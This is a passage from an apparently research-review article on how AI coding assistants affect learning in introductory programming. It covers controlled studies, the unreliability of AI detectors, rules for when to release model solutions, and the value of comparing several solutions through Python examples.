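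**Copilot and code comprehension.** Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students built the first feature without Copilot and the second with it, and took a comprehension test after each. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the work in about half the time. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

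One participant passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 in comprehension, and described the work as "copying and pasting the first solution it gave". As a group, the students produced much more working code with Copilot without understanding more of the application, though they did not understand significantly less either. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, which should have raised their scores. With 15 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

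*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) similarly found that access to AI made no detectable difference to scores on a four-question code comprehension quiz (p = .982). Participants' reaction times, a measure of how much attention the work took up, were 11.2% slower with AI, yet they did not report a higher workload. People are evidently poor judges of how hard they are working with these tools, which may help explain why they also misjudge what they have learned.

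In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) tested whether pupils who had learned with an AI code generator could still write code without it. They taught Python to 69 pupils aged 10 to 17, none of whom had used a text-based programming language before. The pupils worked through 45 tasks over seven sessions, and half the pupils could use Codex to generate code. After each task, all of them modified a program by hand.

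During training, the Codex group's scores were 1.8 times as high as the other group's. A week later, without AI, the Codex group still did slightly better, by *d* = 0.28 on writing code and *d* = 0.41 on modifying it. *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

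Neither difference was statistically significant. If all 69 pupils took the final test, a rough 95% confidence interval for the writing result runs from −0.2 to 0.75. The trial therefore doesn't show that Codex helped, but it makes a large average harm unlikely under those conditions, which were unusually good. Pupils had to change each generated program themselves before moving on, and instructors gave them feedback.

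The average also hid differences between pupils. According to Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, a follow-up analysis found that pupils who let the AI solve whole tasks consistently coded worse without it later. This is a correlation. Nobody assigned pupils to use the tool this way, and weaker pupils may have relied on it more.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 Python programmers to learn Trio, a library new to them, with or without an AI assistant. Trio lets a program run several operations at overlapping times. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write complete solutions to both. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

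The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The effect size was d = 0.74 (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the group without AI scored higher than about 77% of the AI group. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

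These results may not apply to a first programming course. Over half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although InfoQ calls them "mostly junior". The quiz tested concepts, code reading and debugging, but not code writing. Participants took it straight after a single session, so the trial shows a loss of initial learning but not whether a term of practice would close the gap.

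**ChatGPT against web search.** In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) randomly assigned computer science students at or near the end of their first course to solve three C problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. They analysed results from 55 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems, compared with 69% for the search group. But when students answered questions about the work from memory, the ChatGPT group scored lower, at 41% compared with 53% (g = 0.71, where *g* is an effect size similar to *d*). Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52% (g = 0.77).

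The gap did not grow significantly over the two days, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less initially rather than forgotten faster. They also spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which may account for some of the difference. Some of the questions concerned details of the student's own program, and people remember more of what they typed themselves. These results are good evidence that a finished program shows less about what a student remembers when AI helped to write it, but weaker evidence about whether the student could write the next program.

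**Evidence from outside programming.** Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues also describe a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice, but once they lost access they did worse than students who had never had it. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students whose AI gave hints did not have this later disadvantage, but they learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. In a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of that gap may reflect differences between people who wanted help and those who didn't.

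Together, the experiments suggest that AI improves the work students submit more than it improves their learning. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) illustrates the gain in submitted work. Two groups of students swapped access to ChatGPT between assignments, and whichever group had it scored higher. Whether students end up worse off than if they had worked alone seems to depend on how they use the code.

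### Which students still learn

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the participants into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
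| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to exemplar solutions. The two people in it got finished code first, like the four who handed everything over, but then used the assistant to check that they understood it. They had the highest average. Two people are too few to establish that this works, but the result counts against the idea that seeing a complete solution first must ruin learning. In the third row, repeatedly asking an AI to check the code was associated with the lowest scores and the longest times, even though the habit sounds responsible.

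Qiao and colleagues found a similar divide. Students with above-average comprehension switched from writing code to reviewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Those with lower comprehension spent 24% of their time viewing Copilot's responses, about three times the share of the others. So reading AI output is not enough by itself, and students also seem to need to go back to the program and work on it.

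Prior knowledge probably matters too. In the trial with school pupils, those who had scored higher on a test in Scratch, a language made of visual blocks, did significantly better a week later if they had used Codex. The stronger students in *The Widening Gap* knew roughly what code they wanted before it appeared, so they could compare the two. But general experience did not protect the programmers in Anthropic's trial, who were all new to Trio and therefore novices at this task. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

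None of this shows that teaching weak students to use AI like strong ones would give them the same results. A student who asks good questions about a program may do so because they already understand most of it. The experiments randomised access to AI, but participants chose how to use it. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues did test one way of changing behaviour. They found that guiding 42 learners through a problem step by step, and revealing code only as they went, made the learners' estimates of their own ability more accurate than showing them the code did.

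### Signs in students' work

Instructors rarely see how a student produced a program, so they have to rely on indirect signs. Each one has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High homework marks and low exam marks | The student did not solve the homework alone | Resubmissions raise homework marks, while nerves and time limits lower exam marks |
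| A large block of code appears at once | The student pasted it from a chatbot | The student wrote it in another editor or reused an old program |
| The code uses constructs not yet taught | A chatbot chose the approach | The student learned to program before the course |
| Several programs are nearly identical | The students shared a source | A short exercise has few natural solutions |
| The student can't explain or change the code | The student does not understand it | The student has forgotten it or freezes when questioned |

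The gap between homework and exam marks is the easiest measure to compute, but it is unreliable for judging individual students. With unlimited resubmissions, as at Tartu, honest students can also get high homework marks and then score lower in a timed test. The gap is more useful for a whole class. If nearly everyone gets full marks on homework but exam scores range widely, the instructor can no longer use homework marks to identify who needs help.

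Paste records can be more direct evidence. In the first pilot of Anthropic's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. Logs from the coding platform showed them copying the instructions and pasting in code. In a second pilot, around 25% still used AI despite a stricter warning. The participants were paid online workers, not students, but the figures suggest that a rule achieves little in unsupervised work. Students can also easily avoid leaving a paste record by retyping the chatbot's program by hand. The record then shows steady typing, perhaps with a few mistakes that make it look like their own work.

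Advanced code is weak evidence of AI use because first-year students vary widely in programming experience. Of the 55 students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment, 16 had at least three years of programming experience in some language. A student who wants to hide AI use can also ask for a beginner's solution.

Asking the student to change the program is a better test of understanding. Someone who understands the Rainfall loop should be able to make it also report how many negative readings it ignored. Ben would probably struggle with this and Chloe would not, wherever their code came from. The instructor should ask soon, though, and avoid testing memory. In Bergh and Vassar's group without AI, 85% of students could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, but only 65% could two days later, compared with 45% of the ChatGPT group. An instructor who treated forgetting as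 proof of copying would at that point accuse about a third of the students who had worked without AI.

Even a reliable sign of AI use would not show how much a student had learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Signs of AI use in their records were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of major international contests. Someone who uses AI to avoid practice can leave a similar record to someone who uses it to practise more.

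### Why AI detectors do not settle the matter

An AI detector estimates from a program's text whether a model wrote it, but solutions to introductory exercises contain very little evidence of who wrote them. The plain Rainfall loop is about ten lines long and could look almost the same whether it came from a careful student, a textbook or a chatbot. Renaming the variables or asking the chatbot for a different style changes that evidence.

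Detectors also have to keep up with new models. Van Dijk and Zaytsev, in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Project-Based Learning*, cite research in which some tools could detect output from ChatGPT 3.5, but most failed with GPT-4 and its successors, all of which are now old.

False accusations would be a problem even with a fairly good detector. Suppose one flags 80% of AI-written programs and 5% of those that students wrote themselves. (Both rates are made up for illustration.) In a class of 400 where 120 students submit AI-written programs, it would flag 96 of them and also 14 of the 280 who did their own work. About one accusation in eight would be false. Over ten assignments, if the errors were independent, an honest student's chance of at least one false flag would be

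1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The student would have little to offer in defence except drafts or an explanation of the code, and an instructor could have asked for either without a detector.

It is also unclear how much cheating there is to detect. Bernstein and colleagues found that papers often supported concerns about cheating and plagiarism with speculation and argument instead of data. Surveys of AI use don't show how much students cheat, because many courses permit some uses and students may report those too.

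Even a perfect detector would show only where the code came from, not whether the student can write it. It would flag Chloe, who can now write Rainfall by herself, and clear Ben, who typed in the published solution from memory but can't write one himself.

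## Deciding when and in what form to release a solution

An instructor can't reliably tell where a student's code came from, and can't stop students from getting solutions elsewhere. But a course can still offer a solution that someone has checked and matched to what the class has learned, which a chatbot does not. A release rule sets when students see that solution, how much of it they get and what they do with it afterwards.

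| Option | What speaks for it | How it fails when students have a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| After submission or the deadline | Nobody can copy the course's solution before handing in | Students who get stuck ask the chatbot instead of waiting |
| After a genuine attempt | Students have their own program to compare with it | The chatbot can write the attempt |
| On request, with a quota | Students can get past an exercise that has stopped them | The quota limits only the course's solutions |
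| A solution to a similar problem | It shows a method but can't be handed in | The chatbot solves the set problem directly |
| A partial solution | It removes one obstacle and leaves the rest | The chatbot fills in the gaps |
| A full solution to explain or alter | Students have to work on the code | The chatbot writes the explanation or the change |

A student determined to avoid the work can get round all six. Many students are not so determined, and what they do depends on the exercise. In *Observing Without Doing* (2025), students typically wrote and compiled some code before asking an AI about a familiar task, but many asked the AI first when the task involved threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), which were new to them. The type of work matters too. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), six of the nine students who used AI for programming projects copied its code directly,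 but the three who used it to solve short programming quizzes tried to understand the logic and then write the code by hand.

Asking for help before attempting an unfamiliar task can be reasonable, since worked examples help beginners most when they have no method of their own. But students often ask for the answer to the exercise itself. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) cites a finding that students pasted in the entire assignment description in 37% of their interactions with AI. A chatbot usually responds with a complete program, which leaves the student nothing to practise on.

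### Waiting for the deadline or for an attempt

Courses have traditionally published solutions after the deadline, which is easy to organise. *Solution sheet*, an add-on for the widely used course platform Moodle, lets teachers release solution files by hand or at a scheduled time. The main drawback is delay, since a student who gets stuck on Tuesday may have to wait until Sunday, when the next exercises are already out. A smaller problem is that students with extensions can read the solution before they submit.

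Releasing the solution after an attempt shortens the wait, and there is some evidence that trying first helps. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports large experiments on school-level mathematics. Participants who saw AI explanations while practising did better on a test without help than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who attempted the problems before reading the explanations.

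The evidence from programming is thinner. In *Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm*, Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara (2024) tested a more demanding version, in which students attempt a problem before being taught the concept it needs. Students in a first Python course had to keep a record of the most recent readings from a sensor, which is easiest with a list. One group tried this before a lesson on lists and the other afterwards.

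Only 2 of the 7 students who tried first solved the initial problem, compared with 8 of 9 in the other group. Two weeks later, all 7 solved a similar problem, compared with 6 of 9. The later result favours trying first, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). Suriyaarachchi and colleagues also cite work on operating systems in which the advantage seen in other subjects did not appear.

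In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 graduate-level students to three ways of writing hints for faulty programs. One group worked alone, one could see an AI-written hint at any time, and the third wrote a hint alone, then saw the AI's and revised their own. The third group wrote the best hints, but spent more than twice as long as the others on the first activity. Scores on a test at the end of the course did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that trying first helped students learn more.

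A rule of this kind also has to define a genuine attempt. If any submission counts, students can submit an empty function, but if the program must pass most of the tests, the students who most need the solution can't get it. A reasonable compromise is to accept either a program that runs and gives the right answer for one ordinary input, or a sentence explaining where the student got stuck. The check doesn't have to be strict, because a student who can fake an attempt with a chatbot doesn't need the course's solution.

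### Quotas and the Helsinki experiments

In 2019, researchers at the University of Helsinki reported two experiments in which students could see model solutions before finishing an exercise. *Experimenting with Model Solutions as a Support Mechanism* (Nygren, Leinonen et al., 2019) describes the second and compares it with the first.

In the first experiment, students could open any model solution at any time. The researchers knew that some students spent hours stuck on one exercise, and hoped the solutions would also serve as worked examples. Many students seemed to use them sensibly, but a minority used them to get through the course and did badly in the exam. Students who viewed more solutions tended to get lower exam results (r = −0.71, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Students also stopped coming to the walk-in help sessions, perhaps because they were relying on the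 solutions.

The second experiment limited access to solutions in a seven-week Java course with 10 to 40 exercises a week and no lectures. Students earned one coin for every 16 exercises they completed, and could spend it on the solution to an exercise they had not finished. Nygren and colleagues put the limit at about a tenth of the exercises, although one in 16 is closer to 6%. Students needed no coin to see a solution once they had completed the exercise or the deadline had passed. They could submit a solution they had bought and get full credit.

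The analysis covered 147 students who took the exam and agreed to take part, about 57% of the initial class. The median student viewed three solutions, and half the students spent 27% of their coins or less. They mostly bought solutions to hard exercises, and an exercise's average difficulty rating correlated with its number of views (r = 0.77).

Views also rose near deadlines and towards the end of the course. On the first week's deadline day, students completed about 800 exercises and opened about 15 solutions. On the last week's deadline day, they completed about 200 and opened about 60. Time pressure may explain part of the increase, but students also had more coins by then, and the later exercises were larger and more complex. Students were using the help sessions again. The correlation between viewing solutions and exam results was still negative, but weaker (r = −0.46).

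Nygren and colleagues reported that coins let students continue when stuck, helped those who were too shy or embarrassed to ask for help, and encouraged some to do exercises that no longer counted towards their grade. A free chatbot now offers the first two benefits, so students have little reason to save coins. The unrestricted experiment is therefore closer to what courses face today. Its empty help sessions may be the more useful warning, because help sessions let instructors see which students are struggling and why.

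### Why the correlations do not show harm

Neither correlation shows that viewing solutions made students worse at programming. Students who find the course hard need more help and also tend to do worse in the exam, so viewing more solutions would be correlated with lower exam marks even if the solutions had no effect. In the coin experiment, students with programming experience used slightly fewer solutions (r = −0.20).

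A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that solutions have no effect at all, and that how well prepared students are is the only thing connecting views with exam results. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between views and results is the product of two others, the one between preparation and views and the one between preparation and results. With values of −0.68 and 0.68, this gives

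−0.68 × 0.68 ≈ −0.46

which matches the coin experiment. To get −0.71, both values would have to be about 0.84 in size, which is very strong for a single characteristic of students. The unrestricted experiment therefore leaves more room for real harm, especially among the minority who used solutions to get through the course, but it does not establish any.

The weaker correlation also doesn't show that coins made the solutions less harmful. Nygren and colleagues suggest that some struggling students may have dropped out when their coins ran out, whereas unlimited solutions had kept similar students in the course until the exam. Exam scores were also bunched near the top, with a median of 93.3%, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

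Use was measured as the share of a student's coins that they spent, so someone who earned one coin and spent it counted as a heavier user than someone who spent 8 out of 11. Students who completed few exercises had few coins to spend, and probably also did worse in the exam.

Randomly assigning access would separate its effect from differences between students. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes such an experiment with AI help in a course on mathematical proof. While the other group waited for access, students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for previous marks. On a midterm without AI, the groups averaged 69.95 and 71.52, not a significant difference. The experiment tested access to an AI chatbot rather than model solutions, and 16 of the 75 students with early access never used it. Still, it suggests that the effect of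 access can be much smaller than correlations between use and exam marks might imply.

### When students can reveal the answer

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students in an introductory C course three short tasks and a chatbot that would explain but not write code. Students could remove this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button, with no penalty. Half never pressed it, and 14% pressed it on all three tasks.

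Students who used the button on every task averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams. Those who used it on one or two tasks averaged 72 and 73, about the same as those who never used it (73). So occasional use didn't suggest that a student was struggling, but use on every task might help an instructor decide whom to contact. This doesn't show that using the button caused the lower marks.

Students gave time pressure as one reason for requesting solutions, but about half of them requested one whether they started on the second day or the last. Only those who started on the first day differed, at 35%. The weakest quarter of the class made 52% of their solution requests on the last day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter, largely because the weakest students did more of all their work that day. Some students wanted to check a program they had finished. Others admitted to laziness,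 and one asked the instructors, "don't give us the option to be lazy".

Taking the button away would not remove that option. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tight restrictions may send students to ChatGPT, where instructors can't see what they ask. They suggest a course chatbot could instead release the solution to students who have been stuck for a long time.

In an exam, instructors can still release answers and deduct points from students who view them. In *Usage of Hints on Coding-Based Summative Assessments*, Olsen and Fox (2019) studied a software engineering exam in which later questions built on earlier ones. Students could reveal the answer to any question and still get 20% of its points if they pasted the code in the right place, so failing one question did not ruin their chances on later ones.

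In principle, anyone could have got 20% on the coding section this way. But some students took zero rather than reveal an answer, and others revealed it but couldn't fit it into the program. Weak students gained less than Olsen and Fox expected. Evidently, a ready answer didn't much help someone who didn't understand the code around it. The penalty for revealing an answer mattered because students had no other source of answers, so this approach suits supervised work much better than homework.

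### A related example instead of the solution

Another way to help a stuck student is to show a complete solution to a different problem. Ma and Konomi (2026), in *CodeExemplar*, describe a tool that does this with generative AI. The student tries the exercise and can click a button to get a similar problem with working code and a short explanation.

Two problems are structurally similar if they need the same reasoning, and similar on the surface if they share a setting, names and input format. An exercise about averaging snowfall would resemble the Rainfall problem in both ways, so a student could change a few names in its solution and submit it. An exercise about finding the wettest day would look similar but need a different method, which could mislead a beginner. CodeExemplar aims for examples that need the same reasoning but have a different setting.

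Ma and Konomi first tried the idea with 30 students in two class sessions, using examples that an AI model had written and an instructor had reviewed. The 17 students who answered a survey rated the examples an average of 3.76 for usefulness and 4.06 for helping them make progress, on a five-point scale. After trying the tool itself on one problem, 69.3% of students reported a positive impression. Four instructors also liked it, although one noted that students can understand the general structure and still fail on small details.

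These measures show that students and instructors liked the idea, but they can't show whether students learned more, because there was no comparison group and no test of what students could do afterwards. The 13 students who skipped the first survey may also have found the examples less useful. In the finished tool, the AI writes an example whenever a student asks, so no instructor checks it first. A course could avoid this by preparing one reviewed example for each exercise.

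Students may also fail to see how the two tasks are related. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) warns that novices may not recognise two problems as equivalent even when experts do. One of the instructors who tried CodeExemplar suggested that it should explain the connection. One sentence might be enough, such as "both programs stop at a marker and ignore some of the values before it".

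### Making students work on the solution

A partial solution keeps the student working on the assigned exercise. It might be an outline of the steps, a program with gaps, or the right lines in the wrong order. The help can also become more specific with each attempt. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) proposes starting with a prompt to look at a test result or predict an output, then adding a reminder of the concept and one small task.

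Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested several ways of making students engage with AI-written code. In their first experiment, 82 students from a data structures course solved practice tasks with AI. One group received only the code and an explanation. Each of the others had to do more, such as reorder shuffled lines, write a program from an outline or answer questions about the code. Everyone then wrote two similar programs without AI.

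In a second experiment, 42 students each tried plain code and two techniques from the first, Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict. In Lead-and-Reveal, students worked out what each step should do before they saw its code. In Trace-and-Predict, they saw the whole program but had to predict the values of its variables as it ran. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the later tasks without AI.

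| Technique | First experiment | Second experiment | Time taken in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation only | 31.5 | 57.6 | – |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 1.8 times as long |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 2.7 times as long |

The apparently large benefit in the first experiment was not statistically significant, and each group had only 10 or 11 students. In the second, scores were slightly lower with Lead-and-Reveal than with plain code, but again the difference was not significant. In the later tasks, students filled in missing lines instead of writing whole programs.

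Even the improvement in self-assessment with Lead-and-Reveal was modest. The correlation between students' confidence and their scores was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for plain code. Only the Lead-and-Reveal correlation differed significantly from zero, which does not establish that the two correlations differ from each other.

An instructor therefore has no strong reason to build an elaborate system around each solution. A short question takes little time and may help. Making students retype the program looks like a poor choice, since it took about 70% longer than plain code in the first experiment and some students found it tedious.

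### A release rule for Rainfall

The following rule combines an attempt, a related example, the full solution and a new exercise done without help. The experiments above tested only parts of this rule, and its details are matters of judgement. Suppose the instructor sets Rainfall on Monday, due on Friday.

Aino, whose program counts negative readings, submits it on Tuesday. Her program runs and gets [4, 6, 999] right, so it counts as a genuine attempt and the system shows her a related example. This one counts the letters in a speech up to the word "stop", leaving out every "um":

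```python
def count_letters(words):
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if word == "stop":
            break
        if word != "um":
            total += len(word)
    return total
```

For ["so", "um", "yes", "stop", "no"], the function returns 5. Below the code is the question "Which lines should run only for words that count?" This may lead Aino to notice that her own program adds 1 to the count even when it ignores a reading. The example shows how to stop at a marker and skip unwanted values, but not how to calculate an average or handle an empty result, so she has to work those out herself.

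Some students will ask a chatbot at this point. The instructor can show the class beforehand how to ask for an explanation or a similar example instead of the answer. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory course, found that brief instruction improved this kind of prompting, though that does not necessarily make students better at programming.

Aino can see the full solution when her program passes all the tests, when she has submitted another real attempt after seeing the example, or on Friday, whichever comes first. There is no quota, because a quota would only send students to a chatbot. Aino then gives an input on which her first program and the model solution return different results, and explains why. A student whose first program was correct instead describes one difference in how that program and the model solution are written. A chatbot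 could produce either answer, so the instructor uses the answers to start a discussion, not as proof of understanding.

The following week, students have 15 minutes to solve a variant in a supervised lab, without AI or notes. They must average the temperatures recorded before −999, ignoring any below −50 or above 60, and return `None` if no valid temperatures remain. For [-10, 20, 75, -999, 5], the answer is 5.0. Ben, who memorised the Rainfall solution, might change the end marker but still reject only negative numbers. His program would then average 20 and 75 and return 47.5.

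Nygren and colleagues planned a similar step, giving a new exercise to students who bought a solution. The variant has to change more than the names but still test the same thing. Beginners may not see the connection, so the instructor can tell them that the variant uses the same ideas as Rainfall.

A student who fails the variant gets help with the part that went wrong and tries another variant a few days later. If most of the class fails the variant after getting full marks on Rainfall, the instructor should teach the idea again before setting the next exercise that depends on it.

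## Choosing several solutions for students to compare

The release rule gives Aino one model solution to compare with her own program. Becker and colleagues wanted students to see several solutions to the same exercise. Showing several solutions is useful only if they differ in something worth learning and students learn more by comparing them than by studying them one at a time. The AI also has to produce programs that really differ.

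### What has to vary

According to variation theory, learners notice a feature when it varies while the rest stays constant. A student who has seen only one program for a task can't tell which parts the task requires and which parts the programmer chose. A second program that differs in one choice makes that choice visible. If the names, the layout and the kind of loop also differ, the student may notice those instead.

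Becker and colleagues cite two earlier uses of this idea in programming education. Eckerdal and Thuné drew on the theory in 2005 to argue that teachers should provide material showing how a concept can vary. Thompson and colleagues argued in 2006 that suitable variation helps learners understand how approaches differ and which are more efficient. Becker and colleagues present both as arguments about teaching, not as experiments.

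### Three ways to find a duplicate

Suppose the exercise is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns `True` if any number appears more than once. For [4, 7, 9, 7] the answer is `True`, and for [4, 7, 9] it is `False`. The most direct solution uses nested loops to compare every number with every later one:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
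        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

The second solution sorts a copy of the list, which puts equal numbers next to each other, and then scans it for equal neighbours:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    ordered = sorted(items)
    for i in range(1, len(ordered)):
        if ordered[i] == ordered[i - 1]:
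            return True
    return False
```

The third keeps a record of the numbers it has already seen in a set, a Python collection that holds each value only once and can normally look one up without going through the others:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

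All three give the same answers, but they do very different amounts of work. In a list of 1,000 distinct numbers, the nested loops compare the first number with 999 others, the second with 998, and so on. The total is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

comparisons. The set version makes 1,000 lookups. Sorting a shuffled list of that length takes roughly 9,000 comparisons, and the scan adds 999. A lookup takes longer than a single comparison, so the set version is not 500 times as fast, but the gap grows with the list. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work for the nested loops and only doubles it for the set.

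Nobody would notice a difference on a list of ten numbers. And if the first two numbers are equal, the nested loops finish after one comparison, while the second program still sorts the whole list.

| Pair | What changes | What students can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested loops / set | Whether the program remembers earlier numbers | Extra memory can save a lot of repeated work |
| Nested loops / sort and scan | Whether the program rearranges the list first | Putting data in order can make a question easier to answer |
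| Sort and scan / set | How the program brings equal numbers together | One method must process the whole list, while the other can stop early |

Other differences are cosmetic. Students learn nothing new from a version of the third program that calls its set `found` or leaves a blank line before the loop. Replacing the `for` loop with a `while` loop is also cosmetic if the lesson is about efficiency. In the week when students learn `while`, though, they should notice the loop, and the set would distract them.

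Small differences in code can matter a great deal. If the third program starts with `seen = []` and uses `append` instead of `add`, it looks almost the same and still works. But Python searches a list by checking the items one by one, so the program again makes 499,500 comparisons. For a class that knows both lists and sets, the set and list versions may be the best pair to compare, because they differ in little besides the feature the instructor wants to teach.

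### Does comparing solutions help?

Most of the experiments come from school mathematics. In *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017) review their own classroom research, which began with a 2007 experiment on 70 seventh-grade pupils learning to solve equations such as

5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8

One worked example, "Mandy's solution", multiplies out the brackets and reaches y = 3 in five steps. "Erica's solution" treats (y + 1) as a single quantity and takes only three steps, going from 2(y + 1) = 8 to y + 1 = 4 and then y = 3.

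The pupils worked in pairs over three lessons. Some pairs, chosen at random, saw the two solutions side by side. They had to explain why both gave the same answer and why someone might choose Erica's way. The other pairs saw one solution per page, with questions about that solution alone. The pupils who compared solutions improved more than the others at solving equations and in procedural flexibility (knowing several methods and when to use each). The groups did not differ in their understanding of algebraic concepts.

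*It pays to compare*, Star and Rittle-Johnson's follow-up, acknowledges that the first experiment had no later test to show whether the benefit lasted, and that comparison may help only in subjects with fixed rules, such as algebra. It therefore had 157 younger pupils estimate products such as 37 × 29, where several answers are acceptable. Comparing methods again improved flexibility. It also made pupils who already knew more than average about estimation more likely to retain what they had learned about the concepts.

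Teachers can give students several solutions to one exercise or related examples like those in CodeExemplar. In *Compared to what?*, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2009) tested a similar choice by having 162 pupils compare either two methods for one problem or two problems solved by the same method. Those who compared methods gained more conceptual knowledge and flexibility, while all the groups became about equally good at solving equations. A related example may still be better for a student who is stuck.

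Outside this research group, the results are less consistent. *Example-Based Learning with Multiple Solution Methods* (Große and Renkl, 2005) describes two experiments with problems about combinations and probability. In the first, 170 learners studied worked examples in pairs of nearly identical problems. Some saw two methods in each pair, a diagram and arithmetic, while others saw the same method used for both problems. All learners saw each method equally often. Those who saw two methods in each pair did better.

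The second experiment, with 53 university students, did not reproduce this benefit. On questions testing concepts, students who saw one method per pair averaged 5.47 out of 10. Students who saw two methods averaged 5.85 if both were diagrams or both were arithmetic, and 5.47 if they had to connect a diagram with a calculation. Those who saw two methods of the same kind did significantly better than those who saw a mix, and this advantage tended to be larger for students who knew less beforehand. For programming, this suggests showing two programs in the same language and style instead of, say, a program and a flowchart.

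Große and Renkl also recorded students thinking aloud. Students who saw two methods compared methods no more often than students who saw one method per pair. Nobody had asked them to compare, which may explain why the second experiment found no benefit. Rittle-Johnson and Star's pupils, by contrast, had to answer questions about the differences.

### When comparison overloads beginners

Comparing two solutions means keeping both in mind, which can be too much for someone who knows neither. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 236 pupils who had little experience of solving equations. Pupils who hadn't tried any algebra on the pre-test learned more when they studied the methods one at a time, and covered less of the material when they had to compare them. Those who had tried algebra learned more from comparing. General ability in mathematics didn't change this pattern,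 so a course can't assume that its strongest students are ready to compare two unfamiliar methods.

A slower pace removed the disadvantage in the next experiment, which gave 198 pupils an extra 30 minutes, fewer examples and fewer types of problem. Comparing methods now led to more flexible problem solving, including on a test a month later, whatever the pupils already knew. It did not harm their other results.

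That experiment also tested teaching one method first and comparing it with others the next day. To the researchers' surprise, this group learned the least. They suggest that introducing several methods early but delaying the comparison might work better. The result is a slight problem for a course that releases solutions only after an attempt. But a student who has written a working program with nested loops probably knows that method better than a pupil who studied it for one lesson, and knowing one method helped in the earlier experiment.

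All these experiments lasted only a few lessons, and the researchers designed both the lessons and the materials. When Rittle-Johnson and colleagues gave algebra teachers comparison materials for a whole year, the teachers used them much less than expected and their pupils learned no more than other pupils. Classes that used the materials more had better procedural knowledge, but they may also have differed in other ways.

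### An experiment in programming

*Comparing and Contrasting Different Algorithms Leads to Increased Student Learning* (Patitsas, Craig and Easterbrook, 2013) reports the closest test in programming, which repeated the algebra experiment with hash tables in a second university course at the University of Toronto. A hash table, the structure behind Python's sets, calculates a storage position from each value. When two values get the same position, the program has to find another place for one of them. Linear probing tries each following position in turn, while quadratic probing takes larger and larger jumps.

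A random half of the students received a workbook that showed code for the two methods side by side, with instructions to compare the methods. The other half saw the same code one method at a time. In all, 241 students took part in some stage of the experiment, and the main analysis used 165 who had completed a workbook. The table gives their average scores in per cent.

| | Before | One week later | Two weeks later |
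|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing code, one at a time | 37.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Reading and writing code, side by side | 41.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
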